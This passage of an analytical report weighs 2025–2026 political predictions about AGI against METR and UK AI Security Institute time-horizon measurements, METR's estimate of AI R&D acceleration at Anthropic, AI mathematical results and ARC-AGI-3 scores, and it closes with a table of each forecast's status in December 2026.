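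This is the best evidence against reading METR's chart as a measure of useful work, but the exact ratios are unreliable. METR had not measured the long horizons directly, so Naam estimated them from a general index of benchmark scores. Critics also told Naam that some of the companies' tasks might be impossible, which would sharply lower an 80% horizon. If a fifth of the tasks that employees give a model are impossible, the model can't succeed at more than 80% of them, however short they are, and its 80% horizon falls to zero. Even so, a company that could reliably give models week-long projects would probably report a horizon longer than 12 minutes.

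There is also no agreed horizon that counts as AGI. Sarma and colleagues treated software projects of several weeks as a warning sign, not a definition, and the horizon Daniel Kokotajlo requires for automating coding has ranged from one year to three. Raising the threshold from one month to three years adds about five doublings, which delays the date by a year and a half or three years, depending on how fast the horizon doubles.

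*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, recommends looking at the whole curve of success against task length, which contains more information than its 50% point. This is sound advice for officials, because a minister deciding whether AI could replace a tax office needs to know how often it fails at ordinary tasks, and a model with a long 50% horizon can still fail often at short ones.

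### What the British government measured

The institute that Sunak announced in October 2023, later renamed the UK AI Security Institute, began testing advanced models the following month. It published its first general account of the trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025, the day section 1535 became law in the United States. The report covered two years of tests. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presented it as a way to counter hype and misinformation.

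Models completed 9% of the hacking tasks that the institute classed as apprentice-level in late 2023, and half of them two years later. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete a hacking task meant for experts with more than ten years' experience. Digit.fyi reported that models also completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier. They outscored researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts do laboratory work they could not otherwise have done.

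The UK AI Security Institute makes its own estimates of AI models' time horizon for hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time at 80% reliability to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models trained to reason arrived. It later found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above even this faster trend. The institute describes the fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

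The institute's doubling time of 4.7 months is close to METR's 4.3 months (131 days) for all its tasks since 2023. The agreement is useful because the institute, a government body, ran separate tests. The two groups' estimates of the level of capability agree less well. If *b* is 1, METR's curve gives Claude Opus 4.5 an 84% chance of completing an hour-long task, about twice the institute's 40%. The groups used different tasks, and the institute may not have tested that model in time for its report. Whatever the reason, officials should trust either group's estimate of the pace more than its estimate of the level.

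Britain therefore had measurements that could have informed its statements. By the time Clifford wrote his action plan in January 2025, the institute had been testing models for more than a year, but he based his forecast for 2029 on growth in computing power. The plan did not mention that the government's own testers had seen success at hour-long tasks rise from almost nothing.

### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

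From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

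Its main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

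METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Adding that to the original pace of 1 gives the 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI that Lifland and colleagues used when they moved their forecasts to 2027.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders can therefore check the index, but not the case for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

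If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, its effect on researchers' work must be much larger. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who took no part in the assessment, reasons that progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so to double the total through algorithms alone, AI must make them improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff reported a figure of about 12, although people can misjudge their own productivity.

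The public time horizons don't show this acceleration. METR's January figures had the horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024, and the latest reported doubling time is slightly slower, at 3.6 months. Different tasks and short periods could explain the difference, but Mowshowitz (2026) suggests another reason in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The faster trend becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

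Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) simplified the estimate, saying that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier without mentioning the restriction to well-specified tasks. An official who repeated that version would be describing progress on the kind of work AI does best. Mowshowitz takes the estimate seriously but thinks it less likely than not that AI will take over AI research in 2027. He complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

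### Did AI approach human reasoning in 2026?

Von der Leyen did not say what would count as approaching human reasoning, so whether AI has done so depends on what she meant. Her expectation can be tested against AI performance on mathematical proof, unfamiliar puzzles and paid work.

AI has gone well past "approach" in mathematical proof, which mathematicians regard as the purest form of reasoning. In November, AI helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 160 years. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems that many results in computer science relied on. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that its model found the central algorithm without human help. Anthropic's Claude also settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old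 question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

OpenAI also solved half of another Millennium Prize problem by proving that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the outside experts who accepted the proof in November, complained that it gave too little credit to the human work it built on. Mathematicians also build on earlier work, so the complaint is more about giving credit than about the reasoning.

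A better objection comes from 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Their paper, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026), argues that solving famous problems is only a stand-in for the real goal of understanding, though it accepts that AI could solve major problems. If human reasoning means reaching correct conclusions through long arguments, AI met the prediction in 2026, but there is no agreed way to measure understanding if that is also required.

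ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a player copes with something new, using small interactive games without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the aim. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. Two posts by Mowshowitz report that by November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard version and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%. Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. A rise from under 1% to 79% in eight months surely counts as approaching human performance, and the adapted run matched it.

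In Paris, von der Leyen said that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year. The same scores give less support to that forecast. The year ended on 11 February 2026, when AI was doing well on the older ARC-AGI-2, but six weeks later the best models could do almost nothing on its successor. Someone judging the forecast at its deadline could have called it right or wrong. If it was wrong, the error was made by the people whose expectations she was reporting.

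Across the full range of paid work, AI has not met the prediction. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index. Epoch's work is mostly research and writing on a computer, which should suit these models better than nursing or bricklaying. METR's trouble with AI-designed tests suggests the same weakness in judgement.

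Von der Leyen's prediction was about reasoning, not jobs, so proofs and puzzles are fairer tests of it, and it holds up on both. Her critics were right that she had borrowed the prediction but wrong to treat its date as absurd. If she had predicted human-level AI in general, the prediction would be failing with less than four weeks left.

### The other statements in December 2026

The table gives the position of the statements that anyone can check against events.

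| Statement | Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen, Paris, February 2025 | Some expect AI to approach human reasoning by February 2026 | Unclear at the deadline |
| Von der Leyen, May 2025 | AI will approach human reasoning in 2026 | Met for proof and ARC-AGI-3, not for paid work |
| Krishnan, August 2025 | Events have effectively disproved imminent AGI | AGI has not arrived, but the disproof has not held up |
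| House of Lords committee, February 2024 | Existential risks almost certain not to materialise within three years | Correct so far, with two months left |
| Clifford, January 2025 | AI a dominant factor in the economy and security by 2029 | Open |
| Buchanan, March 2025 | Something like AGI by January 2029 | Open |
| British papers, October 2023 | Companies hope for 2030; some laboratory experts say 2028 to 2033 | Open |
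| Lord Ranger, February 2026 | Most experts predict 2040 to 2045 | Date open; wrong about "most" |

Even in August 2025, METR's data did not support Sriram Krishnan's claim that imminent AGI had been disproved. GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was longer than the seven-month trend predicted, and the longest horizon has since grown to about 40 hours. David Sacks's doubt that one company would pull far ahead has held up better. AI now appears to be speeding up research at Anthropic, but OpenAI's best model remains close to Anthropic's on ARC-AGI-3.

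The House of Lords committee will probably be right about its three-year forecast. But Stuart Russell's point to the peers that language models could not carry out long plans is now much weaker. The models' time horizon was 3.6 minutes then and has since grown more than 600-fold, so a committee that held the same inquiry today would need a different argument for its ten-year forecast.

Clifford's forecast concerned the economy and national security, which time horizons do not measure. The part about national security now looks more likely, because the White House treated one company's model as a national security threat in 2026. His forecast depended on progress continuing at the pace of the previous five years, and progress in METR's series has been faster.

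Buchanan's date is the most important one that has not yet passed. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 6,000 hours, or three working years, by the end of Trump's term on 20 January 2029. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach about 520 hours, or three working months. Systems with a horizon near 6,000 hours would almost certainly be as extraordinarily capable as Buchanan expected, at least for software. To meet the definition he quoted, they would also have to do nearly any other cognitive task a person can, including tasks that no program can score.
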